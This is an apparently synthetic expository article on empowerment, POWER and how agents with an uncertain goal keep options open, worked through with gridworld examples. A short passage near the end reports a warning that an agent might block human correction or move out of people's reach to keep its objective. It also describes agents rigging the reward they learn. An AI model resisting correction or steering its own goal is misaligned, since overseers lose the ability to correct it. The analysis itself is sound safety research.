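# Goal uncertainty and keeping options open: when an agent that does not yet know its goal preserves reachable states

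## Background: agents, goals and empowerment

An agent is anything that observes its situation and chooses actions, such as a person, an animal, a robot or a computer program. It faces goal uncertainty when it has to act before it knows exactly what it is trying to achieve. For example, a courier who can start riding now but won't get the delivery address for ten minutes does better to head for the middle of town, where no address is very far away. Economists analyze such cases in terms of option value, the gain from being able to choose after information arrives instead of before. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn to act from reward, face the same problem when a program has to serve many goals.

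To an onlooker, the courier without an address seems to collect options for their own sake. Information theory has a measure of something very close to that, called empowerment. It expresses in bits how much an agent can influence its own future, and its definition doesn't include a goal.

### States, actions and a known goal

The eleven-cell world below is small enough to work out by hand. It consists of a three-by-three room and a two-cell corridor that leads east from the room to a dead end.

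```
1   2   3
4   5   6   7   8
9   10  11
```

Each cell is a *state*, a full description of the agent's situation at one moment. At every time step the agent picks one of five *actions*, which are to move north, south, east or west, or to stay put. If it tries to move into a wall, it stays where it is. The *transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state for each state and action. On this grid they are all zero or one, so "east" in cell 5 always leads to cell 6. On a slippery floor the same action might lead to cell 6 nine times out of ten and otherwise leave the agent in cell 5. Adding a reward, a number that the agent receives for what it does, gives a Markov decision process, the standard model of choice over time. In this model the next state depends only on the present state and action. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every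 state. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives a textbook-length account of the model.

The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step the agent waits for it. In Murphy's example γ is 0.99, and a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step, which gives the agent a reason to hurry. If γ were 1, a detour would not reduce the reward's value, so the agent would have no reason to prefer a short path to a long one.

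Suppose now that the reward is 1 on arrival at one particular cell, the goal, and 0 otherwise. The *optimal value* of a state for that goal is the expected discounted reward from that state when the agent acts as well as possible. Where actions have certain results it takes a simple form:

$$V^*(s,g)=\gamma^{d(s,g)}$$

Here *d* is the smallest number of steps from state *s* to goal *g*. *Transitive RL* (Park, Oberai and colleagues, 2025) bases a training method on this identity, and *GTRL* (2026) also uses it. If γ = 0.9 and cell 8 is the goal, cell 7 has the value 0.9, cell 6 has 0.81 and cell 5 has about 0.73. On this grid, Bellman's equation makes each of these values 0.9 times that of the best neighboring cell, so they can be computed by working backward from the goal.

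An agent that knows its goal should therefore take the shortest path. Park and colleagues use the triangle inequality, which states that the distance from *s* to *g* is never greater than the distance from *s* to some other cell *w* plus the distance from *w* to *g*. The two are equal only if *w* lies on a shortest path. For an agent in cell 7 with cell 8 as its goal, going through cell 5 in the middle of the room would take five steps instead of one and cut the value from 0.9 to 0.59. The conclusion depends on deterministic dynamics and a reward given only for arrival. If the floor is slippery and there is a pit beside the short route, the longer route may be better.

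A *goal-conditioned policy* takes the goal as an input alongside the state. In cell 6 it gives "east" for goal 8 and "west" for goal 4, so one policy covers all eleven goals. The walls and transition probabilities are the same for every goal, and only the reward differs. A goal-conditioned agent, which runs such a policy, needs its goal at *decision time*, when it must choose an action. If it does not have the goal by then, it can have at most a *goal prior*, a probability distribution over the goals it might have.

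The *reachable set* of a state is the set of states the agent can get to from there within a given number of steps. Within one step, the agent can reach five cells from cell 5 (itself and its four neighbors) and two from cell 8, the dead end.

### Empowerment

*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposed a utility function that would not have to be redesigned for each task. The three researchers had noticed that many specific things worth having also widen one's choices. Strong players of the board game Othello try to keep many legal moves available. Money lets a person do more things, and high rank gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates. Their paper *Empowerment*, from the same year, added the example of a bacterium surrounded by sugar, which lives longer and can move to more places because it is well fed.

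To put a number on this they borrowed the idea of a communication channel. A sender transmits a signal, a receiver gets a possibly garbled version of it, and the capacity of the channel is the largest amount of information that can get through on average. Klyubin and his co-authors treated the agent's next actions as the signal sent and the agent's own later observation as the signal received. If the agent sees the whole state, as on the eleven-cell grid, empowerment over *h* steps is

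$$\mathcal{E}_h(s)=\max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_h)} I(A_1,\dots,A_h;\,S_h\mid s)$$

The *A*s are a sequence of *h* actions starting in state *s*, and *S*ₕ is the state the agent ends up in. The agent could draw the sequence from any probability distribution *p*, and the maximum is over all such distributions. *I* is the mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the final state. It equals the entropy of the final state minus the entropy that remains after learning the actions. Entropy measures uncertainty and is one bit for a fair coin toss and zero for a certain outcome.

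Cell 5 is open, so the agent's five actions lead to five different cells. If the agent chose each action with probability one fifth, the five results would be equally likely, and the uncertainty about the result would be log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. Knowing the action would remove all of this uncertainty. Entropy is largest when all outcomes are equally likely, so no other distribution over actions gives a higher value, and the one-step empowerment of cell 5 is 2.32 bits.

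In the dead end, "west" moves the agent to cell 7, and the other four actions leave it in cell 8. The definition uses the best distribution over actions, which here chooses "west" half the time and gives 1 bit. Choosing all five actions equally often would lead to cell 7 only one time in five and give 0.72 bits. The two results, 1 and 2.32 bits, are also the lowest and highest one-step values that Klyubin and his co-authors found in a ten-by-ten maze.

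In *Empowerment*, a survey of the first years of this work, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) give the general rule that empowerment in deterministic worlds is the logarithm of the number of reachable states. We can therefore calculate empowerment at longer horizons on the small grid by counting the states the agent can reach.

| Steps | Cells reachable from cell 5 | Empowerment of cell 5 (bits) | Cells reachable from cell 8 | Empowerment of cell 8 (bits) |
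|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.32 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 10 | 3.32 | 3 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 11 | 3.46 | 6 | 2.58 |
| 4 | 11 | 3.46 | 9 | 3.17 |
| 5 | 11 | 3.46 | 11 | 3.46 |

At five steps, the agent can get anywhere from anywhere, so every cell has the same empowerment. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which an agent with unlimited reach finds no structure in its world. A very short horizon has a similar, smaller defect. At one step, cell 6, in the doorway, ties with cell 5 because both have four free neighbors. The horizon is a free choice, and it can change which states have the highest empowerment.

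When actions have noisy outcomes, empowerment no longer depends only on the number of reachable cells. If the floor of the corridor is slippery and "west" fails one time in ten, the agent can still reach two cells from the dead end, but empowerment there falls from 1 bit to 0.76 because the final position is a less reliable indicator of the agent's action. If the agent ended up in a random cell regardless of its action, empowerment would be zero, however many cells it could reach.

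Empowerment depends just as much on what the agent can observe. Klyubin and his co-authors computed five-step empowerment on an unbounded grid containing a box. Without the box, empowerment is 5.93 bits because the agent can reach 61 cells. Near a box that would not move, it fell as low as 5.86 because the box blocked some paths. Near a box that the agent could push and see, it rose as high as 7.79 because the agent could reach the same cell with the box in different positions. When the agent could still push the box but not see it, empowerment was 5.93 everywhere because the box's position was no longer part of what the agent observed.

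Empowerment measures what an agent could do from a state. The distribution that achieves the maximum in the formula is used only to calculate this measure, and an agent that seeks empowerment does not draw its actions from it. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) calls the maximum "potential empowerment" and uses "effective empowerment" for the mutual information that a particular set of learned skills achieves when one picks among them at random. Algorithms that train agents to acquire varied skills without a reward generally maximize effective empowerment, although papers do not always distinguish the two. The 0.72 bits and the 1 bit of the dead end are a small example of the difference.

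Empowerment only ranks states, so an agent needs an extra rule to choose actions. The usual rule is greedy, taking the action whose next state has the most empowerment. An agent in cell 7 that looks one step ahead would go west to the doorway, which has 2.32 bits, and avoid the dead end. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, tested the greedy rule on a standard control problem, a pole hinged to a cart that the agent can push left or right. Their controller computed empowerment over ten steps and balanced the pole without being instructed to keep it up. Once the pole leans past a certain angle, it falls whatever the cart does, and empowerment there is zero.

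### From no goal to a late goal

The inventors of empowerment offered their slogan, "everything else being equal, keep your options open", as a rule of thumb for somebody who does not know what to do. Later work kept this restriction. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) present empowerment as an incentive for an agent when it has no specific task. In their 2013 survey, they hypothesized that evolution has produced organisms that behave as if they were maximizing empowerment when they have no specific goal. They also warned that an agent that maximizes empowerment will not go to a goal state with little empowerment, so on the grid it would never deliver anything to cell 8.

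Having no goal is different from not yet knowing one's goal, and the 2008 paper moves from the first condition to the second when it addresses the objection that someone might want the pole to fall to the right. A controller that maximizes empowerment would fail at that. But an agent that starts with the pole upright can easily drop it to the right, while an agent that starts with a fallen pole cannot raise it. The paper concludes that a state of high empowerment is a good guess at where to be when a goal may suddenly emerge. This argument rests on one example, and it does not assign probabilities to the possible goals or specify when the goal arrives. Five years later, the survey still listed as an open question the situations in which maximizing empowerment helps with a later task.

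Klyubin and his co-authors also suggested that, with a long enough horizon, maximizing empowerment could account for the pursuit of particular targets, even without goal uncertainty. A predator that runs down its prey spends energy and so has fewer options for a while, but the meal prolongs its life and gives it more options later. Their argument may hold for food, but it does not extend to goals in general. Reaching cell 8 does not increase the agent's future options, and with a long horizon, empowerment is the same in every cell of the small grid.

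The definition of empowerment doesn't include a goal, but most agents that people study or build have goals. When does an agent with goals act as if it were maximizing empowerment? The proposed answer is that it does so when it is uncertain about its goal at decision time. Research on this connection is ongoing. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) examines a channel from a person's goal to the course of events, which an assistant acts to widen.

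The claim that an agent unsure of its goal will seek empowerment still needs testing. One reason to doubt it is that the empowerment formula does not include the goal prior. An agent that is 95 percent sure its goal is cell 8 has the same empowerment in cell 7 as an agent with no idea of its goal, though the first has good reason to go east. (A related measure called POWER does include a distribution over reward functions; *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines it through average optimal value.) If the claim is right, an agent in cell 7 that will learn its goal one step later, with all eleven cells equally likely, should move west. Such an agent walking into the dead end would be evidence against the claim. So would an agent going west when it already knew its goal was cell 8, unless something other than uncertainty could explain the detour.

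## Goal known, goal revealed later, goal never revealed

The agent can undo every move on the eleven-cell grid, so a wrong guess about its goal only wastes time. The effect of learning the goal late is easier to see in a world where one move cannot be undone.

### The room and the hub

Suppose an agent starts one step from a room and one step from a hub. The room has a door that opens only inward. From the room, goal A is one step away and goal B is unreachable, so entering it is a committing action. From the hub, a one-way corridor leads to each goal, and both corridors are two steps long. Reaching its own goal earns the agent a reward of 1, discounted by γ per step. Reaching the other goal earns nothing, and reaching either ends the episode. The agent's goal is A with probability *q*, which is at least one half, and otherwise B. The numbers below use γ = 0.9.

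If the agent knows from the start that its goal is A, it should enter the room. It then reaches A in two steps and earns 0.81, whereas going through the hub takes three steps and earns 0.729.

If the agent learns its goal only after the first step, it can take the correct corridor from the hub and earn 0.729 whichever goal it has. From the room it can reach only A, which is the right goal with probability *q*, so it earns 0.81*q* on average, or 0.405 at even odds. The hub is better when γ³ exceeds *q*γ², which means when *q* is below γ, here 0.9. An agent that is 85 percent sure of A should therefore still go to the hub, while one that is 95 percent sure should go to the room.

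Finally, suppose the agent never learns its goal. It can only maximize average reward, which is *q* for ending at A and 1 − *q* for ending at B. A is at least as good as B, and the room is the faster way to A.

| When the agent learns its goal | Room | Hub | Values at *q* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first step (goal A) | γ² | γ³ | 0.81 and 0.729 |
| After the first step | *q*γ² | γ³ | 0.405 and 0.729 |
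| Never | *q*γ² | *q*γ³ | 0.405 and 0.365 |

An agent that will never learn its goal is just as uncertain when it chooses as one that will learn its goal a step later, but it acts like the agent that already knows. Uncertainty about the goal therefore makes the hub worthwhile only if the agent also expects to learn more about the goal while it can still use the information.

How likely must that be? Let *r* be the probability that the agent learns its goal right after the first step, and suppose that otherwise it never does. With probability *r* the hub is worth γ³. With probability 1 − *r* it is worth *q*γ³, because an agent that has learned nothing should take the corridor to A. Comparing this with the room's *q*γ² gives the condition for choosing the hub:

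$$r>\frac{q(1-\gamma)}{\gamma(1-q)}$$

At even odds the threshold is 0.11, so a one-in-nine chance of learning the goal in time is enough. The threshold rises to 0.26 when *q* is 0.7 and 0.44 when *q* is 0.8, and it reaches 1 when *q* equals γ. A more patient agent has a lower threshold. With γ at 0.99 and even odds, a chance of about one in a hundred is enough.

The agent could also wait at the hub. If it is sure to learn its goal at step *T*, the hub is worth γ to the power *T* + 2, which beats the room as long as γ to the power *T* exceeds *q*. At even odds, waiting is worthwhile if the reveal comes at step six, when γ to the power *T* is 0.53, but not at step seven, when it is 0.48. If the reveal is equally likely at each step until it happens, the threshold for that probability is the same 0.11. An agent at the threshold waits nine steps on average, longer than it would accept for a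 fixed date. This is because, with discounting, a chance of an early reveal adds more value than an equal chance of a late one takes away.

### Goal-averaged value and POWER

With more than two goals, one needs a general measure of how good a state is to be in when the goal is revealed. The goal-averaged value of a state is its optimal value averaged over the goal prior. The hub's optimal value is 0.81 for either goal, so its goal-averaged value is also 0.81. The room's optimal value is 0.9 for A and 0 for B, so if the two goals are equally likely, its goal-averaged value is 0.45. With the same odds, the starting point, which is two steps from A and three from B, has a goal-averaged value of 0.77.

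A goal need not be a single place. It can be any reward function *R* that assigns a reward to each state, and the goal prior is then a distribution over reward functions. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, start from the goal-averaged value in this wider sense and change it in two ways. They subtract the reward of the current state, because the agent is already there and no choice of its own can affect that reward. They also rescale the result, because a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Writing V̄(*s*) for the goal-averaged value of state *s* and R̄(*s*) for its reward averaged over the prior, the definition is

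$$\text{POWER}(s)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\big(\bar V(s)-\bar R(s)\big)$$

Multiplying by 1 − γ turns the total into something like a per-step average, and dividing by γ removes the discount on the first step that still counts. In the example, with even odds, the hub has a POWER of 0.09 and the room has 0.05.

The paper calculates POWER for three states of a small world where each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. In a terminal state the agent can only stay, and POWER is 1/2, the average of one draw. In a state where the agent can either stay or move to a neighbor and remain there, POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. In the third state the agent can also stay or move to a neighbor, but it must return from the neighbor on the next step. It can therefore collect the neighbor's reward only every other step, and POWER falls between the other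 two values, at 0.59 for γ = 0.9.

Turner and colleagues also prove that if two states are each one step from the other, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ times the range of possible rewards. For a patient agent, then, any large difference in POWER between neighboring states comes from a move it cannot directly take back. (Their better-known theorem, that most reward functions favor keeping options, concerns agents that already know their reward function.)

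Unlike empowerment, POWER depends on the prior. When *q* is 0.95, the room has higher POWER than the hub. A prior that rewards only being in the terminal state gives that state the highest POWER.

### The delayed-specification theorem

Research on side effects provides a general version of the room-and-hub result. A robot rewarded only for crossing a room may break the furniture because its designers didn't think to include furniture in its objective. They can correct the objective afterwards, but the furniture stays broken. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) treat this as a problem of acting before the true objective is known.

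Their model is a kind of assistance game, in which a person knows the reward function and a machine acts on the person's behalf without knowing it. The person does nothing until the reveal time, then sends the machine the whole reward function in a single message. The world has finitely many states. Both observe the current state, and the person's actions do not affect it. The reveal time is random, and its distribution does not depend on the machine's actions. Until then, the machine has only its goal prior and cannot learn more about the goal. The paper compares the machine to a driver without a customer, who can wait near many likely pickups.

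Once the message arrives, the machine can do no better than follow an optimal policy for the reward function it contains. The only thing left to choose is the prefix policy, the one the machine follows before the reveal. Let *t* be the reveal time and *s*ᵢ the state at step *i*. The theorem gives the expected reward of any prefix policy, multiplied by 1 − γ:

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{t}\gamma^{i}\,\bar R(s_i)\right]+\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{t+1}\,\text{POWER}(s_t)\right]$$

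The left-hand term is the average reward the machine collects until the message reveals its goal. The right-hand term is its POWER in the state it is in when the message arrives, discounted for the delay. The proof takes four steps.

1. Write the machine's reward as a discounted sum over all time steps, and multiply by 1 − γ.
2. Cut the sum at the reveal. Before step *t* the prefix policy determines which states the machine visits. From step *t* on, the machine acts optimally for the true *R*, so the rest of the sum is the optimal value of *s*ₜ for *R*, times γ to the power *t*.
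3. Average over the goal prior. The machine chose its path without knowing *R*, and the reveal time depends on neither, so the path contains no information about *R*. The average of *R*(*s*ᵢ) is therefore R̄(*s*ᵢ), and the average optimal value of *s*ₜ is V̄(*s*ₜ).
4. Use the definition of POWER to replace V̄(*s*ₜ) with R̄(*s*ₜ) plus γ/(1 − γ) times POWER(*s*ₜ). The extra R̄(*s*ₜ) joins the earlier rewards, and the discounted POWER remains.

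In the example, an agent that learns its goal after the first step collects nothing before the reveal. For the hub, the formula gives 0.81 × 0.09 = 0.0729, and dividing by 1 − γ gives the 0.729 in the table. The same calculation recovers 0.405 from the room's POWER of 0.05.

If every state has the same average reward, the best prefix policy is the one that maximizes expected discounted POWER at the moment of the reveal, and the route there makes no difference. If every state has the same POWER, the agent should collect as much average reward as it can. Most situations lie between these extremes, where a state can be a good place to receive a goal but a poor place to earn reward in the meantime.

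### A constant chance of learning the goal

With an arbitrary distribution of reveal times, the best action may depend on the clock. An agent that expects its goal at step ten can spend the first few steps elsewhere and then hurry back to the hub. If the probability *p* of learning the goal is the same at every step, however, the passing of time changes nothing, and a fixed rule is enough. Turner and colleagues prove that the best prefix policy in that case is the optimal policy of an ordinary Markov decision process with a substitute reward and a substitute discount factor:

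$$R'(s)=(1-p)\,\bar R(s)+p\,\bar V(s),\qquad \gamma'=(1-p)\,\gamma$$

At each step, the agent stays ignorant of its goal with probability 1 − *p*, and the state contributes its average reward over the possible goals. With probability *p*, the agent learns its goal in that state, and the state contributes the average value the agent can achieve from there. The discount factor shrinks because the agent's ignorance may end at any step. This result is useful because computers can solve ordinary Markov decision processes efficiently, whereas problems with hidden information are intractable in general.

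Take *p* = 0.2 and even odds in the room-and-hub world. The substitute discount factor is 0.72. Waiting at the hub pays a substitute reward of 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.162 at every step, for a total of 0.417. The room pays 0.09 and then goal A pays 0.5, for a total of 0.324. The hub is better, as it should be with *p* above 0.11. (The proof drops constants that do not affect the ranking. Dividing by 0.8 here restores the actual expected rewards, 0.521 and 0.405.)

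Dividing the substitute reward by 1 − *p* gives R̄(*s*) + [*p*/(1 − *p*)] V̄(*s*). The weight on V̄(*s*), the term for keeping goals within reach, equals the odds that the agent learns its goal at any given step. These odds go to zero with *p*, so under a constant reveal probability, an agent that expects correction later has less reason to protect its options. Turner gets this backwards in his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*. He writes that the weight goes to infinity as *p* goes to zero, and infers that an agent should be more conservative the later it expects correction. His paper with Saxena and Tadepalli does not contain the remark.

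The two limits of the theorem match the two ends of the table. If the reveal comes before the first step, the prefix policy never runs, and the agent pursues its known goal. If *p* is close to 1 but the agent must take one step before learning its goal, the substitute discount factor is close to zero, and the agent should move to the neighboring state with the highest value averaged over goals. At the late end, the substitute reward approaches the average reward, and the agent should treat that average as its real goal.

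Turner and colleagues state the late limit in terms of the expected reveal time, which is slightly too loose. An agent that learns its goal after one step with probability one half, and after a million steps otherwise, has an expected reveal time of about half a million steps. It still belongs at the hub, because its chance of learning the goal after one step is far above the 0.11 threshold. The late limit requires that the chance of learning the goal within any useful time goes to zero. It also requires discounting, because with γ equal to 1 only POWER counts, however late the reveal.

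The same structure appears when vehicles move continuously through a plane. *Optimality and robustness in path-planning under initial uncertainty* (Qi, Dhillon and Vladimirsky, 2021) considers a Mars rover that knows a few possible destinations and their probabilities, and will hear from Earth which one to visit. The rover tries to minimize its expected travel time. If the message comes at a fixed time, the rover should go to the point, among those it can reach by then, with the lowest expected travel time to the destination. If the message arrives at a constant rate, the problem becomes a discounted one with that rate as the discount, much like the result for constant *p*.

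The example has four destinations around an obstacle, a nearby waiting place that is good compared with its surroundings, and a distant one that is the best overall. The rover should drive to the distant place if the average wait is 0.4 time units, or even 0.05. At about 0.033, the message will probably arrive while the rover is on a bad stretch of road, so it should settle for the nearby place. A rover that should keep its options open for a long wait may therefore do best with a more limited set of options for a short one.

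### The gridworld test

Turner and colleagues accompanied the theorem with an experiment in two small grid environments. In both, the agent's specified task is to reach a green goal cell. In Options, it should do so without pushing a crate into a corner, where the crate would be stuck. In Damage, it should avoid bumping into a person who paces back and forth.

The experiment compared two agents. One followed the optimal policy for the specified task. The other used attainable utility preservation (AUP), an earlier method from Turner's work on side effects. AUP subtracts a penalty from the task reward for every change, up or down, in the agent's ability to earn each of 20 randomly generated rewards, compared with doing nothing. The researchers then scored both agents as if a person had corrected their objective at step 10. The score is the true reward from the first ten steps plus the optimal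 value, under the true reward function, of the agent's state at step 10. Neither agent had seen the true reward functions.

Across 1,000 random reward functions, the AUP agent scored higher on 78 percent in Options, with a mean gain of 15.59 and a median gain of 10.27. In Damage, it scored higher on 49 percent, with a mean gain of 1.22 and a median of −0.03. With a discount factor of 0.996, the highest possible score is 250, from a reward of 1 at every step forever, so the mean gain in Options is about 6 percent of the maximum. The random rewards average one half in every state, so both agents collect about the same reward on average in the first ten steps. Nearly all of the mean gain must therefore come from the difference in where the agents are at step 10.

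The theorem is about expected reward, so the relevant figures are the means. Both favor the AUP agent, but the gain in Damage is close to zero. The researchers did not know why the two environments differed. One possible reason is that bumping into the person closes off few options that a random reward function would reward.

They also scored the agents on a reward function that matched the designers' intentions, with 1 for being at the goal and −2 for causing the side effect. The AUP agent was ahead by 472 in Options and 495 in Damage, as expected, since its inventors had designed it to pass these cases. The reversed reward function, which rewards the side effect, is more informative. The AUP agent trailed by only 2 in Options and 20 in Damage. It had not caused the side effect but could still do so after step 10, so it lost little more than the reward of the first ten steps.

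The experiment checks the scoring rule rather than the theorem, which is already proved. It tests whether the rule gives a high score to AUP, a method that researchers built to avoid side effects. For random goals, the rule clearly does so in one of the two environments. The AUP agent is not a solution of the assistance game, and Turner and colleagues say they have not derived any existing method from their result. With random rewards that have the same average everywhere, the optimal prefix policy would ignore the green cell and head for the state with the highest POWER by step 10, but they did not run that agent.

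The test also cannot distinguish between different reasons for leaving things alone. AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses, whereas in the theorem a gain is good. The researchers tried a variant without the absolute value in the penalty, which penalized gains and rewarded losses. It produced the same behavior up to step 10 and therefore the same scores.

### When the goal arrives in pieces

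In the theorem, a single message reveals the goal. Goals often become clear gradually, and Qi and colleagues include one such case, in which a rescue vehicle searches for a person at one of four sites. Three drones fly ahead to the closest sites and report as they arrive. Each report either locates the person or rules out one site and raises the probabilities of the others in proportion. The vehicle can still plan by working backward from the last report, but it needs a separate plan for each stage of its knowledge.

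When information is noisy, the agent's confidence also matters. *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty* (Wang, Vladimirsky and Bizyaeva, 2026) places an agent on a line with a known reward at one end and a reward of unknown size at the other. The agent gets noisy readings of the unknown reward at set times and is penalized for both time and effort. In one illustration, the known reward is 1 and the agent gets three readings. If its estimate after the second is 1.90, it goes to the uncertain reward without waiting for the third. If the estimate is 0.85, it drifts toward the known reward and puts off the decision. If the estimate stays at 1.10, the agent still changes its movement because it is now more confident in that estimate.

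Delay was optimal most often when the two rewards were hard to tell apart and waiting was cheap, and this held for two quite different models of how the agent moves. The benefit of waiting also runs out. If the standard deviation of the error is σ, the next reading after *j* readings can improve the expected reward by at most

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi j(j+1)}}$$

which falls roughly in proportion to 1/*j*. As long as waiting for a reading costs more than traveling to the chosen reward, there is a point after which further readings cannot justify the delay. In the paper's example, with σ at 0.5 and a waiting cost of 0.05 between readings, that point comes after the eighth. A theory with a single complete message has no such gradual decline. It treats the agent as fully ignorant until the reveal, and so it can overstate how long an agent should stay uncommitted while evidence is coming in.

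### When the agent's behavior affects what it learns

Step 3 of the proof assumes that the agent's path does not affect the reveal. Wang and colleagues drop this assumption by letting the readings become more precise as the agent approaches the uncertain reward. The agent should then sometimes move toward the option it currently thinks is worse. In one comparison, the first reading put the uncertain reward slightly below the known one. When precision was the same everywhere, the agent moved toward the known reward. When precision improved with proximity, it moved toward the uncertain reward to get a better reading. The second reading put the uncertain reward slightly above the known one, and only the agent that had moved toward it was in a position to benefit.

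The room-and-hub world allows the same thing. Suppose nobody tells the agent its goal, but the agent can see it from a lookout one step beyond the hub. Going there, returning to the hub and taking the correct corridor takes five steps and earns 0.59, compared with 0.405 for the room at even odds. The lookout has a lower goal-averaged value than the hub because both goals are a step farther away, so an agent that only moved toward high POWER would stop at the hub and not learn its goal.

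A more serious failure occurs if the agent can affect which goal it ends up with. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent what career to pursue and adopts the answer as its goal. Banking gives a reward of 10 and medicine gives 1. If the mother would say banker and the father doctor, the child can choose its goal by choosing whom to ask. The paper calls such a learning process riggable, because the agent's policy changes the reward function it should expect to learn. If both parents would give the same answer, asking uncovers a fact about the world, and the process is uninfluenceable.

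In a middle case, an agent will play White in a game of chess if a coin lands heads and Black if it lands tails, with a reward for its own side winning. Before the toss, it can swap the two rewards. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is not riggable, but after the swap the agent earns its reward by losing, which is much easier than winning. Armstrong and colleagues show that riggable processes can be worse still, because an agent may accept a guaranteed loss under every reward function it is learning about in order to push the result in one direction.

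Being able to control which goal is revealed removes the reason to keep options open. If the agent in the one-way room could make the message name A, and the message determined its goal, the room would be worth 0.81, compared with 0.729 for the hub. The agent would do better to commit to the room early and make A its goal.

The timing of the reveal may also depend on the agent. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent sharing an environment with people might prevent them from correcting it so that it can keep pursuing its current objective, or might move so far away that they cannot easily reach it. An agent in their game would have no incentive to block the reveal, because it is judged by the true reward and learning that reward sooner can only help, so the danger comes from agents that do not fit the model. Qi and colleagues leave the case in which the agent's path affects the reveal time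 for future work.

### When the prior is wrong or missing

The theorem also assumes that the agent has the right goal prior, which Turner and colleagues concede is hard to specify in practice. They suggest that existing methods for avoiding side effects may produce reasonable behavior without depending much on the prior, but they do not prove this.

In the room-and-hub world, when the goal arrives after the first step, overestimating *q* loses much more reward than underestimating it. If the agent believes *q* is 0.5 but it is actually 0.95, it goes to the hub and earns 0.729, when the room would have earned 0.77 on average. If it believes *q* is 0.95 but it is actually 0.5, it enters the room and earns 0.405 on average instead of 0.729, a loss eight times as large. The losses differ because entering the room makes one goal unreachable, while going to the hub only adds a step.

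An agent that doubts its prior can plan for the worst prior within some distance of its best estimate. Qi and colleagues let an imagined opponent move a share δ of the probability from the easiest destinations to the hardest. They show that this raises the expected travel time from a given waiting place by at most δ times the difference between the longest and the shortest trip. Small errors in the prior therefore add little travel time if the agent can always reach every destination. In the room-and-hub world, an agent that is 95 percent sure of A should enter the room if it trusts that figure, but go to the hub if it guards against an error of more than five percentage points.

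Another response is to plan without a prior. *Deferred-Decision Trajectory Optimization* (Elango, Sarsılmaz and Açıkmeşe, 2025) presents a planner for vehicles such as a spacecraft descending to Mars, when it isn't known in advance which of several landing sites are rocky. The planner keeps as many sites reachable as possible for as long as possible. The resulting path looks like a tree, with a trunk that serves several sites and a branch wherever the spacecraft has to give one up. Because delay burns fuel, the planner also caps the path's total cost.

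The cap partly replaces the probabilities and discounting in the theorem, but it does not distinguish likely targets from unlikely ones. Such a planner would choose the hub even if A were 99 percent likely, unless the cap allowed only two steps of travel.

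## What is preserved: average value, reachable states and empowerment compared

The delayed-specification theorem implies that an agent waiting for its goal should try to be in a state with high POWER when the goal arrives. The theorem does not involve empowerment. But when outcomes are deterministic, goals are equally likely and the deadline is fixed, an agent that prepares for an unknown goal and an agent that maximizes empowerment rank every state in the same order. Dropping any one of these conditions can reverse the ranking.

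### Counting reachable states

Suppose there are *N* states, each equally likely to be the goal, and every action has a certain result. The agent learns its goal in state *s* and succeeds if it is at the goal exactly *n* steps later. Its chance of success is

$$\Pr(\text{success}\mid s)=\frac{|\mathcal{R}_n(s)|}{N}=\frac{2^{\mathcal{E}_n(s)}}{N}$$

Here ℛₙ(*s*) is the set of states the agent can be in after *n* steps. The first equality holds because the agent can reach every goal in this set and no others. The second holds because empowerment in a deterministic world is the base-2 logarithm of the size of the set. A logarithm preserves order, so the state with the most empowerment also has the best chance of success, and each extra bit of empowerment doubles that chance.

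With a two-step deadline on the eleven-cell grid, an agent that is in cell 5 when it learns its goal succeeds 10 times out of 11, compared with 3 for an agent in the dead end. The goal can also be measured in bits: specifying one of eleven equally likely cells takes log₂ 11, or 3.46 bits, and an agent can reach every cell if and only if its empowerment equals that figure. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* measures channel capacity over a whole stretch of time, not per step, so that it can be compared with log₂ *N*.

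The two agents rank states alike, but they may choose different paths if the reveal time is random. Suppose the goal is equally likely to be revealed at either of the next two steps, and the agent must reach it one step later. One route leads through two rooms with four exits each. The other leads through a one-way corridor into a hall with eight exits. An agent on the first route can reach four states whenever the goal is revealed. On the second route it can reach one state or eight, which is 4.5 on average, so the second route gives the better chance of success. But the first route has 2 bits of empowerment at each step, while the second has 0 bits and then 3. An agent that adds up empowerment along the way, like the one in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, therefore takes the first route. The two agents differ because the chance of success is proportional to the number of reachable states,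 while empowerment is the logarithm of that number and grows more slowly.

### When actions can miss

If outcomes are uncertain, the agent should respond to each possible goal with the action that is most likely to lead there. Its chance of success is then

$$\Pr(\text{success}\mid s)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s'}\max_{a}\,p(s'\mid s,a)$$

where *a* stands for a whole sequence of *n* actions. An agent that never learns its goal has a chance of 1/*N* whatever it does, because it always ends up in exactly one state. The sum is therefore the factor by which learning the goal in time multiplies the chance of success. In a deterministic world the sum is just the number of reachable states.

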